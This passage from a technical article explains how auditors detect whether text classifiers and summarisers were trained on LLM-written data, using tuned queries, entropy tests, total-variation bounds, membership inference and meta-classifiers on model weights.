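To set the threshold $\tau$ without training a meta-classifier, she trains ten reference classifiers on real data and ten on synthetic data, then computes the same average for each. For example, if the real group scored between 0.90 and 0.93 and the synthetic group between 0.95 and 0.98, she could choose 0.94. If the two groups' scores overlap, she picks the threshold that classifies the most reference classifiers correctly.

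The variant with human-written texts works in the opposite direction, because a synthetic classifier should be less sure about them. Wu and colleagues measure this uncertainty by entropy and call the target synthetic if

$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{c} C(x_i)_c \log C(x_i)_c > \tau,$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. With natural logarithms, a spam filter that returns 0.97 and 0.03 has an entropy of 0.13 for that email. One that returns 0.61 and 0.39 has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

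They chose these measures after comparing three candidates. The table gives the percentage of targets that each candidate classified correctly with 200 texts, averaged over the all-synthetic classifiers and the single-LLM mixtures. Accuracy here is the share of the texts that the target labels correctly.

| Texts | Accuracy | Confidence in the correct label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-written | 76.5 | 87.0 | 78.2 |
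| Human-written | 72.1 | 73.5 | 79.6 |

Accuracy on LLM-written texts is a poor way to distinguish classifiers trained on real data from those trained on synthetic data. They suggest this is because both kinds tend to label such texts correctly, which fits with the classes in LLM text being easy to tell apart.

They prefer entropy for human-written texts because it takes the probabilities of all classes into account. That reason may hold for news, but it can't explain much for reviews or spam, which have only two classes, so one probability determines the other. In those cases, entropy and confidence in the correct label differ mainly in how they treat mistakes, because entropy measures how sure the classifier is, whether or not it is right. If a filter gives a spam email a spam probability of 0.03, its confidence in the correct label is 0.03, but its entropy is the same as if it had given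 a probability of 0.97.

The confidence test is much more accurate with more texts. For spam filters trained on mixtures with GPT-3.5 text, it was right 62.4% of the time with ten LLM-written emails and 92.4% of the time with 200. The result with ten emails also varied widely from run to run, presumably because it depended on which emails the auditor picked. An auditor can send 200 emails through a filter's normal interface without much difficulty.

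### Tuned queries against text queries

In the main comparison, the tuned audit used five queries, a meta-classifier and 100 reference classifiers. The text audits used 200 texts, a threshold and 20 reference classifiers. The table gives the percentage of DistilBERT targets that each audit classified correctly, averaged over the three tasks.

| Audit | All-synthetic | Single-LLM mixtures | Four-LLM mixtures |
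|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned queries | 98.9 | 96.2 | 89.2 |
| Human-written texts, entropy | 93.2 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| LLM-written texts, confidence | 88.2 | 86.8 | 86.9 |

For the four-LLM mixtures, the figure for LLM-written texts comes from a query set with texts from all four LLMs.

Tuned queries came first in every column and were more consistent. For all-synthetic classifiers, their standard deviation was 0.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for LLM-written texts.

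Human-written queries detected all-synthetic classifiers better than LLM-written ones did, but they did little better than guessing on mixtures. Wu and colleagues explain that a classifier with 10% synthetic training data has still learned mostly from human text, so it is about as confident on human text as a real classifier. In the toy example, the mixture and the real filter both give human-written spam a probability of 0.88, so an auditor who sends only human-written emails cannot tell them apart. LLM-written emails would let her distinguish them, because the mixture has also learned patterns in the LLM's writing.

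The classifiers' accuracy on the original task supports this account. The film-review classifiers lost about ten points of accuracy when their training data was all synthetic, but far less when even a tenth of it was human. A modest amount of human text seems to restore most of a classifier's skill with human text, and the signal that the entropy test relies on then disappears.

The figures for single-LLM mixtures average over all ten shares, so it is hard to tell how little synthetic text an audit can detect. An accuracy of 96.2% means about four mistakes among 100 targets, and only five of those targets were trained on data with 10% synthetic text. If all the mistakes were among those five, the tuned audit would miss most classifiers with that share and still have the same average accuracy. A firm that used an LLM only to add examples to a scarce class might well have a share that small.

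### Mixtures from several LLMs

The four-LLM mixtures are probably the most realistic test, since a developer may use several LLMs or buy data of unknown origin, but they also give the least clear result. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for each task and base model. The middle columns differ only in which LLM wrote the auditor's 200 texts, and "all four" is a random mix.

| Base model and task | Human | ChatGLM3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Mistral | All four | Tuned |
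|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | 52.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 91.4 | 93.7 |
| DistilBERT, news | 74.4 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.7 |
| DistilBERT, spam | 72.0 | 89.2 | 85.8 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 92.3 |
| BERT, reviews | 55.4 | 89.2 | 72.6 | 83.6 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| BERT, news | 65.8 | 69.4 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| BERT, spam | 67.6 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 78.4 | 90.6 | 84.0 |

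For spam filters built on BERT, emails from GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 93.2% of the time, compared with 84.0% for tuned queries. Emails from ChatGLM3 and the mix of all four also beat the tuned queries. In three of the six rows, at least one set of texts did better than tuned queries.

This count is somewhat unfair to tuned queries, because an auditor would have to know in advance which LLM's texts to send. The table shows no simple rule for choosing. GPT-3.5 emails are the best choice for BERT spam filters, but GPT-3.5 reviews are the worst of the LLM-written options for BERT review classifiers. An auditor who didn't know the developer's LLMs would do better to send the mix, which Wu and colleagues adopted as their default. Tuned queries beat the mix in four of the six rows, averaging 87.2% against 85.0%. Each test had only 100 targets, so a two-point difference is two classifiers.

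Tuned queries have a clear advantage for single-LLM mixtures, at more than nine points on DistilBERT, but only a slight one for four-LLM mixtures. The researchers say the BERT results lead to similar conclusions. Those results do support the conclusion that human-written texts work poorly, but the results on spam don't support a general preference for tuned queries.

### How much of the gain comes from continuous inputs?

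The comparison cannot resolve this, because the audits differ in more than their inputs. The tuned queries are used with a meta-classifier trained to interpret the outputs, while the text audits average 200 outputs and compare the result with a threshold. Part of the gain may therefore come from the meta-classifier, which an auditor could just as well train on a target's responses to ordinary emails.

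The difference in the number of reference classifiers probably matters less by itself. Wu and colleagues tried up to 200 reference classifiers with the threshold test and found little benefit beyond 20, unsurprisingly, since the auditor only has to find one number, the threshold. A meta-classifier could make better use of the extra reference classifiers by learning which of the 200 emails separate synthetic from real filters well and which only add noise to the average.

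Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test a trained meta-classifier with ordinary texts as queries, or with vectors left at their random starting values. Without these controls, it is unclear whether the higher accuracy comes from the tuning, the freedom to leave the vocabulary or the meta-classifier. Results from images suggest that the meta-classifier could account for much of it. With the same kind of meta-classifier, ordinary images came within seven points of tuned ones in the study of digit classifiers, and random inputs did about as well as independently tuned ones in the work on probe generators.

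The missing experiments would help a buyer with only black-box access decide whether to negotiate for the filter's parameters. If a meta-classifier on 200 ordinary emails reached 95% on single-LLM mixtures, she would have little reason to do so.

Five tuned queries did better on average than 200 texts, so each tuned query must carry far more information about the target's history. This efficiency could help if a firm charged for queries or limited their number, but a firm that lets an auditor insert vectors is unlikely to object to 200 emails.

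### What an audit costs

The 100 reference classifiers for a tuned audit cost $6.70 to $9.10 to train, depending on the task, and the 20 for a text audit cost $1.34 to $1.82. These figures exclude the LLM fees for generating the synthetic texts and the work of collecting human-written ones, which may well be the larger expense for a specialised task.

The difference of five to seven dollars is unlikely to influence anyone's choice of method, which will usually depend on access to the target. An auditor with white-box access can afford both kinds of audit. She could also use less data, with some loss of accuracy. In a test on all-synthetic review classifiers, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 87.0% when each reference classifier had a third as many training texts.

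### Text summarisers

The same researchers audited summarisers on two tasks, one using news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and the other using articles from the BBC. People wrote all the articles in the training data, but an LLM could have written the summaries. Each audit compared the target's summaries of 200 real articles with human-written ones.

With ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap in wording, accuracy averaged 88.0% across all scenarios and reached 99.0% for summarisers trained only on synthetic data on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each reference summariser took over ten minutes to train, so training 20 cost about $13.

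Human-written queries remained useful here even for four-LLM mixtures, with accuracies between 73% and 85% depending on the task and the measure. For classifiers, their accuracy averaged 66.3%. A likely reason is that a summariser's output contains much more information than the few probabilities a classifier returns. If LLMs wrote some of the summariser's training summaries, their wording can show in its summary of a human-written article. A spam filter's output for a human-written email can't show an LLM's influence in a comparable way.

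### Which LLM wrote the training data?

An LLM provider that suspects a breach of its terms needs to know whether its own model produced the training data. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the tuned audit to identify which of the four LLMs had produced it. For film-review classifiers trained only on synthetic data, the audit was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the trace includes something specific to each LLM, at least in classifiers trained this way.

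This was a favourable case because the reviews came from zero-shot prompts, so the LLM chose nearly all of the wording. A paraphrase retains some of the original author's content and perhaps some of the phrasing, which may make the LLM harder to identify. A developer might also mix in human text. The audit always attributes the data to one of the four candidates, even if a fifth LLM wrote it. Before accusing anyone, a provider would need a "none of these" option and reference classifiers trained on many other LLMs' output.

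A provider that has kept the texts it generated for a customer can test whether a model learned from those particular texts. This may be better evidence than the general style of the provider's LLM. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of this kind for LLMs. One of its case studies tests whether developers fine-tuned a model on given documents from Cosmopedia, a public collection of synthetic text. The framework has one test for a single document, another for a whole collection, and a third that picks out the suspicious part of a collection while explicitly controlling the error rate. However, the auditor needs the candidate documents, and a buyer of a spam filter would not have them.

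Paraphrasing could complicate that approach. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026), which aims to help data owners detect unauthorised training, treats paraphrasing as a way to evade an audit and uses an LLM to paraphrase datasets for its tests. A developer who paraphrased someone else's emails to hide their source would produce synthetic data much as the developers in the news and spam experiments did, and might leave the trace that a text audit looks for.

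## Does full access reveal more than queries in principle?

An auditor with a spam filter's parameters has at least as much information about it as a customer who can only send it emails. How much more she could learn with unlimited skill and computing time is partly a mathematical question.

### The best possible audit

Suppose a firm trained its filter either on human-written emails only (history 0) or with some synthetic ones (history 1), and the auditor considers both equally likely. Neither history leads to a single filter, because the result also depends on which emails the firm collected, their order and the random starting values. Let $P_0(m)$ be the probability that history 0 produces the model $m$, and $P_1(m)$ the same for history 1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

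$$\text{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_m \big| P_0(m) - P_1(m) \big|.$$

It is 0 if both histories produce every model equally often, and 1 if no model can come from both. The auditor's best strategy is to name whichever history makes the model in front of her more probable. Her accuracy is then

$$\sum_m \frac{1}{2} \max\big(P_0(m), P_1(m)\big) = \frac{1 + \text{TV}(P_0, P_1)}{2},$$

because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference. No other rule does better. In the game that Suri and Evans defined for distribution inference, the total variation distance is the largest advantage an auditor can have.

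In this made-up example, training can produce only four filters. The last two columns give the spam probability each filter returns for two test emails.

| Filter | Probability under history 0 | Probability under history 1 | Answer to email 1 | Answer to email 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

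The distance is half of $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3$, or 0.4, so the best possible accuracy is 70%. An auditor with the parameters achieves this by calling A and B real and C and D synthetic. If she can only send email 1, she can't tell A from C or B from D. The answer 0.9 has a probability of 0.6 under history 0 and 0.4 under history 1, which reduces the distance to 0.2 and her best accuracy to 60%. Email 2 separates A and B from C and D, so sending it brings her best accuracy back to 70%.

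Queries can never reveal more than the parameters, since an auditor who has the parameters can compute the answers herself and apply any rule a customer might use. This remains true if the customer chooses each email based on earlier answers, or if the interface adds random noise. Queries lose information when models that suggest different training histories give the same answer, as A and C do for email 1, but a well-chosen query, such as email 2, may lose none.

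The bound also lets us infer a minimum total variation distance from an observed accuracy. On mixtures of human text and text from one LLM, the tuned queries of Wu and colleagues gave the right verdict 96.2% of the time, so the distance is at least about 0.92, apart from sampling error. The weights of those filters must therefore contain strong evidence of their training history. If a meta-classifier that reads flattened weights does little better than guessing on such filters, its method is failing to extract that evidence.

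The bound assumes the auditor knows $P_0$ and $P_1$. A real auditor has to estimate them from a limited number of reference classifiers, so more information can still lead to a worse verdict, as it often did in distribution inference.

### How many queries determine a function?

In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) asked how many queries an auditor would need to learn everything about a network's behaviour. They considered analytic networks with $q$ parameters. A network is analytic if, near any point, a power series describes it exactly. Two analytic functions that agree on a small region agree everywhere. A network is analytic if its activation functions (the functions each neuron applies to its weighted input) are analytic, and common smooth choices such as tanh and the sigmoid qualify.

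For almost any choice of $2q + 1$ probes, any two such networks with the same architecture compute the same function if their outputs match on every probe.

The case of a single parameter shows where the number $2q + 1$ comes from. As the parameter varies, the answers to two probes trace a curve in the plane. The curve may cross itself, and at a crossing two different functions give the same pair of answers. Changing the probes slightly moves the crossing but usually doesn't remove it. With a third probe, the curve runs through three-dimensional space, where a slight change almost always removes the crossing. For $q$ parameters, a pair of networks has $2q$ adjustable numbers, and each probe adds the condition that both networks give the same answer to it. Each condition typically removes one dimension from the set of pairs that the probes can't tell apart. After $2q + 1$ conditions, only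 pairs that compute the same function are left.

Sarangi and colleagues also show that this number is almost the smallest that works in general. They construct networks with sine activations for which whole regions of possible probe sets fail if the auditor uses $2q - 2$ or fewer probes. Some kinds of network may need fewer probes.

No such result holds for ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Three ReLU neurons can form a "hat", a function that is zero everywhere except for a small triangular peak:

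$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - c + \varepsilon) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - c) + \text{ReLU}(x - c - \varepsilon) = \max(\varepsilon - |x - c|,\, 0).$$

Suppose an auditor probes a network at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Hats centred on $c = 0.6$ with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$ are both zero at all five points, but at 0.6 the first returns 0.05 and the second 0.02. However many probes she adds, a narrower hat still fits in a gap between them. An analytic function can't be nonzero only inside such a gap, because if it is zero on an interval, it is zero everywhere.

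An auditor can still identify a ReLU network approximately. If she draws enough probes at random, any network that matches the target on all of them will, with high probability, also match it on nearly all other inputs from the same source. Sarangi and colleagues give a formula for how many probes are enough. For a target with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and one output (30,401 parameters), the formula gives about 1.2 billion probes to be 95% sure that any matching network differs from the target on at most 1% of inputs.

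### Reading the hidden layers

An auditor with white-box access can also record every hidden neuron's output on each probe, which greatly reduces the number of probes she needs. A neuron with two inputs has three unknowns, two weights and a bias. If the auditor knows the neuron's inputs and output and can invert its activation function, each probe gives her one linear equation, and three probes are usually enough to solve for them. She can use the same probes to solve for every neuron in a layer, then move on to the next layer.

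In a fully connected network, the auditor therefore needs only one more probe than the width of the widest layer. If the network above used tanh, 101 probes with hidden activations would almost always determine every weight, compared with 60,803 probes to determine just the function from outputs. The activation function must be analytic, invertible and not a polynomial.

For transformers, Sarangi and colleagues prove a similar result only for stacks of attention layers, without the feed-forward and normalisation layers that BERT also has. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens. When the input is a single token, there is nothing to average, so the output depends only on the matrix that transforms the token. Once single-token probes have revealed that matrix, one longer probe reveals how the layer weights the tokens. For a stack with vectors of length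 $d$ and up to $h$ attention heads (parallel copies of attention) per layer, $d(2h + 1) + 1$ probes are enough. For a stack with DistilBERT's dimensions ($d = 768$, $h = 12$), that is 19,201 probes.

Hidden activations also helped in experiments. Sarangi and colleagues compared their meta-classifier HiddenProbe, which reads all the hidden layers, with the probe generator of Kahana and colleagues, which reads only outputs. On small transformers trained to sort AG News articles, HiddenProbe raised Kendall's $\tau$ for ranking the networks by accuracy from 0.885 to 0.916, and the best method that read the weights reached 0.914. On classifiers of photographed house numbers, HiddenProbe raised $\tau$ from 0.873 to 0.957. For networks that each store an image of a digit or a piece of clothing, the gain was less than one percentage point. None of these tasks concerns the origin of training data.

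Wu and colleagues' meta-classifier uses only output probabilities, even though an auditor with white-box access could also record the hidden activations with almost no extra computation. But for one query of 20 vectors, the outputs of DistilBERT's six layers contain 92,160 numbers, which brings back the risk of overfitting.

### Why five queries can be enough

For DistilBERT's 66 million parameters, $2q + 1$ is about 132 million probes. The tuned audit uses five, which is far too few to identify the filter. But to choose between two histories, an auditor only needs to know which one makes the model more probable. In the example with four filters, one email with two possible answers was as good as full access, and tuning searches for queries of that kind.

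The theorem may not strictly cover these filters. BERT uses only analytic functions, but the usual code for classifying text with DistilBERT adds a ReLU layer, which is not analytic, just before the output.

Sarangi and colleagues prove a second theorem that is closer to an auditor's task. If a property varies continuously with the function a network computes, and the inputs and parameters stay within fixed limits, then some meta-classifier can approximate the property to any desired accuracy from $2q + 1$ probes. The probability that a filter is synthetic, given its function, may well be such a property. The theorem guarantees that the meta-classifier exists, but doesn't specify how many reference classifiers an auditor would need to find it.

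### Behaviour, parameters and data

The theorem also requires continuous probes, and a customer can send only text. Two filters can agree on every possible text and still differ on other vectors. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number, the vocabulary has three tokens with the embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and a filter reads one token at a time. Adding

$$x(x - 1)(x - 2)$$

to the filter's internal score changes nothing for any token, but at $x = 0.5$ it adds 0.375. For anyone who cares how the filter treats email, the two versions are the same product. An auditor who cares about its history may still find the difference useful, since two training sets could lead to filters that treat emails alike but respond differently between the tokens.

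A classifier's parameters can reveal facts about its training that the function it computes doesn't. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weight is 2 and its outgoing weight is 3, it contributes $6 \cdot \text{ReLU}(x)$ to the output, the same as if both weights were $\sqrt{6}$. An auditor can't distinguish these two cases with queries. But many developers use weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and this sum is 13 in the first case and 12 in the second. Weight decay therefore pushes the two weights towards equal size, and an auditor who reads them might learn whether the developer used it.

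The embedding table is a more useful example for a spam filter. During ordinary fine-tuning of a classifier, gradients change a token's vector only if the token occurs in the training data. An auditor could compare the filter's table with BERT's public one and list the tokens that never occurred in the firm's emails, if the firm trained the table and didn't apply weight decay to it. This check follows from how gradient descent works and requires no reference classifiers. Tuned queries bypass the table, so they can't reveal its contents.

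Even the complete parameters don't determine the training data. Fitting a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the same result as fitting one to (0, 0) and (2, 2), and someone who has only the line can't tell which pair produced it. In terms of total variation,

$$\text{TV}_{\text{text answers}} \;\le\; \text{TV}_{\text{function}} \;\le\; \text{TV}_{\text{parameters}} \;\le\; \text{TV}_{\text{training records}},$$

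where the function includes the token lookup and the last term refers to a complete record of the data and the procedure. The auditor can lose information at each step. How much she loses depends on the question, and for questions about a single record researchers disagree about the answer.

### Is the loss enough to detect a single record?

In membership inference, the two histories differ by one record $z$, such as one email. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the record's label. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label, so anyone who sees the output probabilities can compute it.

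Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that the loss is all an auditor needs from the target. They assume that training on the records $z_1, \dots, z_n$ produces parameters with probability

$$P(\theta \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, z_i)\Big),$$

where the temperature $T$ measures how random training is. Models with a low total loss are the most probable. Now compare the probability of $\theta$ with and without $z$ in the training set. The losses on all the other records appear in both and cancel, which leaves

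$$\log \frac{P(\theta \mid z \text{ in the training set})}{P(\theta \mid z \text{ not in it})} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T}.$$

Here $\tau(z)$ is the typical loss on $z$ of models trained without $z$. The formula depends on the target model's parameters only through the model's loss on $z$. An auditor who doesn't know the other training records has to average over what they could be, but that doesn't change the conclusion.

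Suppose the firm's filter gives the correct label of an email a probability of 0.97, for a loss of 0.03, while filters trained without the email all give 0.61, for a loss of 0.49. If the email had a 50% prior probability of being in the training set, the probability after seeing these losses is 61% for $T = 1$ and 99% for $T = 0.1$, so more randomness in training (a higher $T$) protects the record better. The auditor still needs reference classifiers to estimate $\tau(z)$, because some emails are so easy that every filter has a low loss on them. Methods that compare every record's loss with the same fixed threshold do not account for this.

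Sablayrolles and colleagues report that an attack based on this formula outperformed, on two collections of photographs, earlier attacks that used shadow models. They also suggest that their result explains why no published white-box attack had beaten the best black-box ones.

They also apply the general form of the rule to differential privacy, which guarantees that no single record can change the logarithm of the probability that training produces a given model by more than $\varepsilon$. If an auditor starts at 50%, she can become at most $50\% + \varepsilon/4$ sure that a record was in the training set, even if she sees all the parameters. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 50.25%. The guarantee weakens as more records differ, so it would do much less to hide whether an LLM wrote thousands of the training emails.

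Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumed distribution, which fits a training method that adds carefully scaled noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of finite size, each based on a small batch of examples. The parameters it reaches depend on the curvature of the loss as well as its value.

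Their alternative starts from two minima of the training loss, $\theta_0^*$ without the record and $\theta_1^*$ with it. Roughly speaking, the auditor checks which of them is closer to the target's parameters. If the loss is approximately quadratic near the minima, then

$$\lVert \theta - \theta_1^* \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta - \theta_0^* \rVert^2 = 2\, a \cdot b + \lVert b \rVert^2, \qquad a = H^{-1} \nabla L_0(\theta), \quad b = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z),$$

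where $L_0$ is the loss on the other training records, $n$ is the number of records, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. The vector $a$ points from the minimum without the record to the model, and $b$ measures how far the record shifts the minimum. A small or negative result suggests that the record was in the training set. The full formula adds the record's own loss and some minor terms for weight decay.

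Computing this requires the target's gradients and Hessian, the learning rate and other training settings, and the rest of the training data. Suri, Zhang and Evans conclude that black-box access is not sufficient for optimal membership inference. Their formula shows only that the loss on the record itself is not sufficient. An auditor who could send an analytic network enough continuous probes to determine its function could in principle build a copy and compute gradients from that. The formula also assumes, among other things, that removing one record leaves the Hessian unchanged.

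### How strong is the evidence for using parameters?

Suri, Zhang and Evans turned the formula into a test, the Inverse Hessian Attack, and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box attack. LiRA compares the target model's loss on a record with the losses of reference models trained with and without that record. The comparison used 128 models per task, each trained on a random half of the data, so LiRA had 127 reference models for each target. The table gives the AUC in percent.

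| Task | Loss alone | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting purchases into 100 categories | 53.1 | 64.4 | 70.3 |
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 50.0 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Items of clothing | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

On the purchases, the new attack found 13.7% of the members with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, compared with 4.7% for LiRA. The attacks were close on the other two tasks, and LiRA did better on the digits.

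But the Inverse Hessian Attack also uses every other training record, which LiRA doesn't. To test whether this explains the gain, Suri, Zhang and Evans gave two black-box attacks the same knowledge and ran them on a smaller version of the purchase data. These reached 73.7% and 63.3%, against 79.1% for the Inverse Hessian Attack. They attribute the difference to parameter access. However, ordinary LiRA reached 76.7% in the same comparison without the extra knowledge, so the two black-box attacks evidently used it poorly. A better black-box attack might match the Inverse Hessian Attack.

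The white-box attack also depends heavily on that knowledge. When the auditor had only 90% of the other records, the attack's AUC fell from 79.1% to 73.3%. With 20%, it fell to 57.7%, slightly below the AUC from using the loss alone. An outsider auditing a spam filter would have none of the firm's records. The attack suits a firm, or a regulator with access to the firm's data, that wants to know how much the filter leaks and would rather not set aside data for reference models.

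On a larger network, with four layers instead of two, the Inverse Hessian Attack reached 69.1%, compared with 84.3% for LiRA. Adjusting a setting that stabilises the inversion of the Hessian raised the attack's score to 76.8%. Preparing the exact Hessian took 43 minutes even for the small networks, and a less demanding approximation took 85 seconds per record. Suri, Zhang and Evans acknowledge that the attack is impractical for most models, and that nobody knows how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

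In at least one case, the parameters can add nothing. *Parameters or Privacy*, a 2022 analysis of how membership inference depends on model size, points out that some large models reach a training loss of exactly zero. Anyone who labels the zero-loss records as members is then always right, assuming that unseen records have nonzero loss.

Not all later researchers have accepted the objection. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, arguing that the best strategy depends mainly on the loss. It also argues for studying black-box attacks because attackers rarely have the parameters. The current evidence supports using black-box attacks for an outside audit. The theoretical objection to the loss-only result seems sound, but the experiments show a large gain from white-box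 access only when the model is small and the auditor knows almost all of the training data.

### The case for white-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader argument about the access needed to audit AI systems in general for safety and fairness. When it was written, outside auditors of the leading systems mostly had black-box access. The paper argues that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor picks. Black-box tests are therefore unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. And an auditor who sees only the final output can't tell the model's behaviour from that of a filter placed in front of it.

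White-box access lets an auditor use gradients to search for failures, study the model's internal computations, and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. In a training audit, it also lets her submit tuned queries and be sure that they reach the classifier itself.

Developers may refuse to hand over parameters because they fear leaks. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any computation on the model but not copy it. This would be more than enough for a tuned audit.

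They also argue for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, code and training data. For questions about the origin of data, this may be more useful than access to the parameters. The total variation bound limits an auditor who has only the model, but not one who can read the firm's data files and its bills from an LLM provider. The second auditor has to trust that these records are genuine and complete, though an audit of the filter could help to check them.

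*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it describes as the minimum for an informative audit because such access provides concrete evidence about the specific system. Black-box audits also work for any type of model, carry fewer risks than audits with greater access, and show how the system would behave in practice. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be both necessary and insufficient. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more. Behaviour in practice matters less for a training audit, because a filter's response to a vector that no customer could send may still be good evidence of how the firm trained the filter.

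## Can such audits reach large models and name their teachers?

The tuned audit needs about a hundred reference classifiers. Wu and colleagues could train that many for $7.20 because DistilBERT has only 66 million parameters and each copy learned from a few thousand short texts. They expect the method to extend to LLMs but did not audit any. If the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters and nothing else changed, a hundred reference models with seven billion parameters each would cost about $760, which many companies could afford. But developers often fine-tune LLMs on far more text. A thousand times as much text would raise the cost to about $760,000, and the auditor would have to pay it again for every new base model.

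The auditor may be able to avoid most of this work by learning from models that other people have already fine-tuned, testing for one suspected teacher, or comparing the text a model generates with a suspected training set.

### Learning from families of fine-tuned models

Most public models descend from a small number of pre-trained ones. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that 20 families accounted for half of them. A family, which they call a Model Tree, consists of one pre-trained model and all models fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate versions.

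To test whether weights are easier to interpret when networks share a starting point, researchers trained 1,000 small image classifiers, each on 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50. Half started from random weights. The other half formed a family, all starting from one network that had trained for a single epoch on 25 different classes. A linear meta-classifier then predicted from the weights which classes each network had learned. It was right 84.4% of the time for the related networks and 50.2% for the unrelated ones, where guessing gives 50%. Training the meta-classifier on networks from other families as well made it less accurate. With 350 related networks it again reached 84.4%, but when the researchers added 1,050 networks from three other families, its accuracy on the original family fell to 72.4%.

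But a shared pre-trained ancestor can't be enough for such an audit to work. Wu and colleagues' text classifiers also had one, and a meta-classifier given all their weights at once still did little better than guessing.

Horwitz and colleagues read one layer at a time. Even so, a layer of a vision transformer may hold 590,000 weights, and a linear meta-classifier that answers 100 yes-or-no questions about them has 59 million parameters of its own. Their method, ProbeX, sends probes through the layer instead. If $X$ is the layer's weight matrix and $u_1, \dots, u_r$ are the probes, the prediction is

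$$\hat{y} = T \sum_{l=1}^{r} M_l \, f\big(V^\top X^\top u_l\big).$$

The matrix $V$ compresses the response to every probe, $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, $M_l$ processes the response to probe $l$, and $T$ turns the sum into answers. Training adjusts the probes and all these matrices together, about 2.3 million numbers, and takes under ten minutes on a small GPU. These probes enter in the middle of the network, so the auditor needs its weights, whereas the probe generators of Kahana and colleagues pass their probes through the entire network.

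For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned 4,000 image classifiers from four pre-trained models. Each classifier learned 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a public collection of small photographs, and ProbeX predicted which classes it had learned. ProbeX's average accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 66.4% for the linear meta-classifier. Each class made up only 2% of a classifier's fine-tuning data, less than the smallest share of synthetic text that Wu and colleagues tried. But a new class may well leave a stronger trace in a network than a change of author, because the network has to learn a new distinction.

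### What to compare the weights with

When a layer has more inputs than there are probes, different weights can produce the same responses. For example, if a neuron's two input weights are either $(1, 0)$ or $(1, 3)$, the probe $(1, 0)$ produces a response of 1 in both cases. Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in *What Linear Probes Miss*, remove some of this ambiguity by multiplying the response by the weights a second time, which gives $(1, 0)$ in one case and $(1, 3)$ in the other. Their method combines four views of the layer. Two come from sending probes through it once, from the input side and from the output side, and the other two add the second multiplication.

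Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, keep the four views but change what goes into them. Every member of a family has weights of the form

$$W = W_{\text{pre}} + \Delta,$$

where $W_{\text{pre}}$ is the same for all of them and only the displacement $\Delta$ depends on the fine-tuning data. So they subtract a reference from the weights before probing. Huster and colleagues had done the same with the pre-trained weights when they looked for backdoors, but Shin and colleagues also compared several references. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the CIFAR-100 task. ResNet is a convolutional network, and the other three are vision transformers that learned from their pre-training images in different ways.

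| What the meta-classifier probes | ResNet | Supervised ViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, one view (enlarged ProbeX) | 89.9 | 89.2 | 77.0 | 69.9 |
| Raw weights, four views | 91.1 | 92.4 | 81.2 | 77.9 |
| Weights minus a random matrix | 91.2 | 92.3 | 82.5 | 76.8 |
| Weights minus the pre-trained weights | 96.8 | 95.9 | 83.8 | 77.9 |
| Weights minus the family's average | 95.4 | 95.5 | 84.8 | 77.8 |
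| Weights minus a learned reference | 97.3 | 96.5 | 85.2 | 79.1 |

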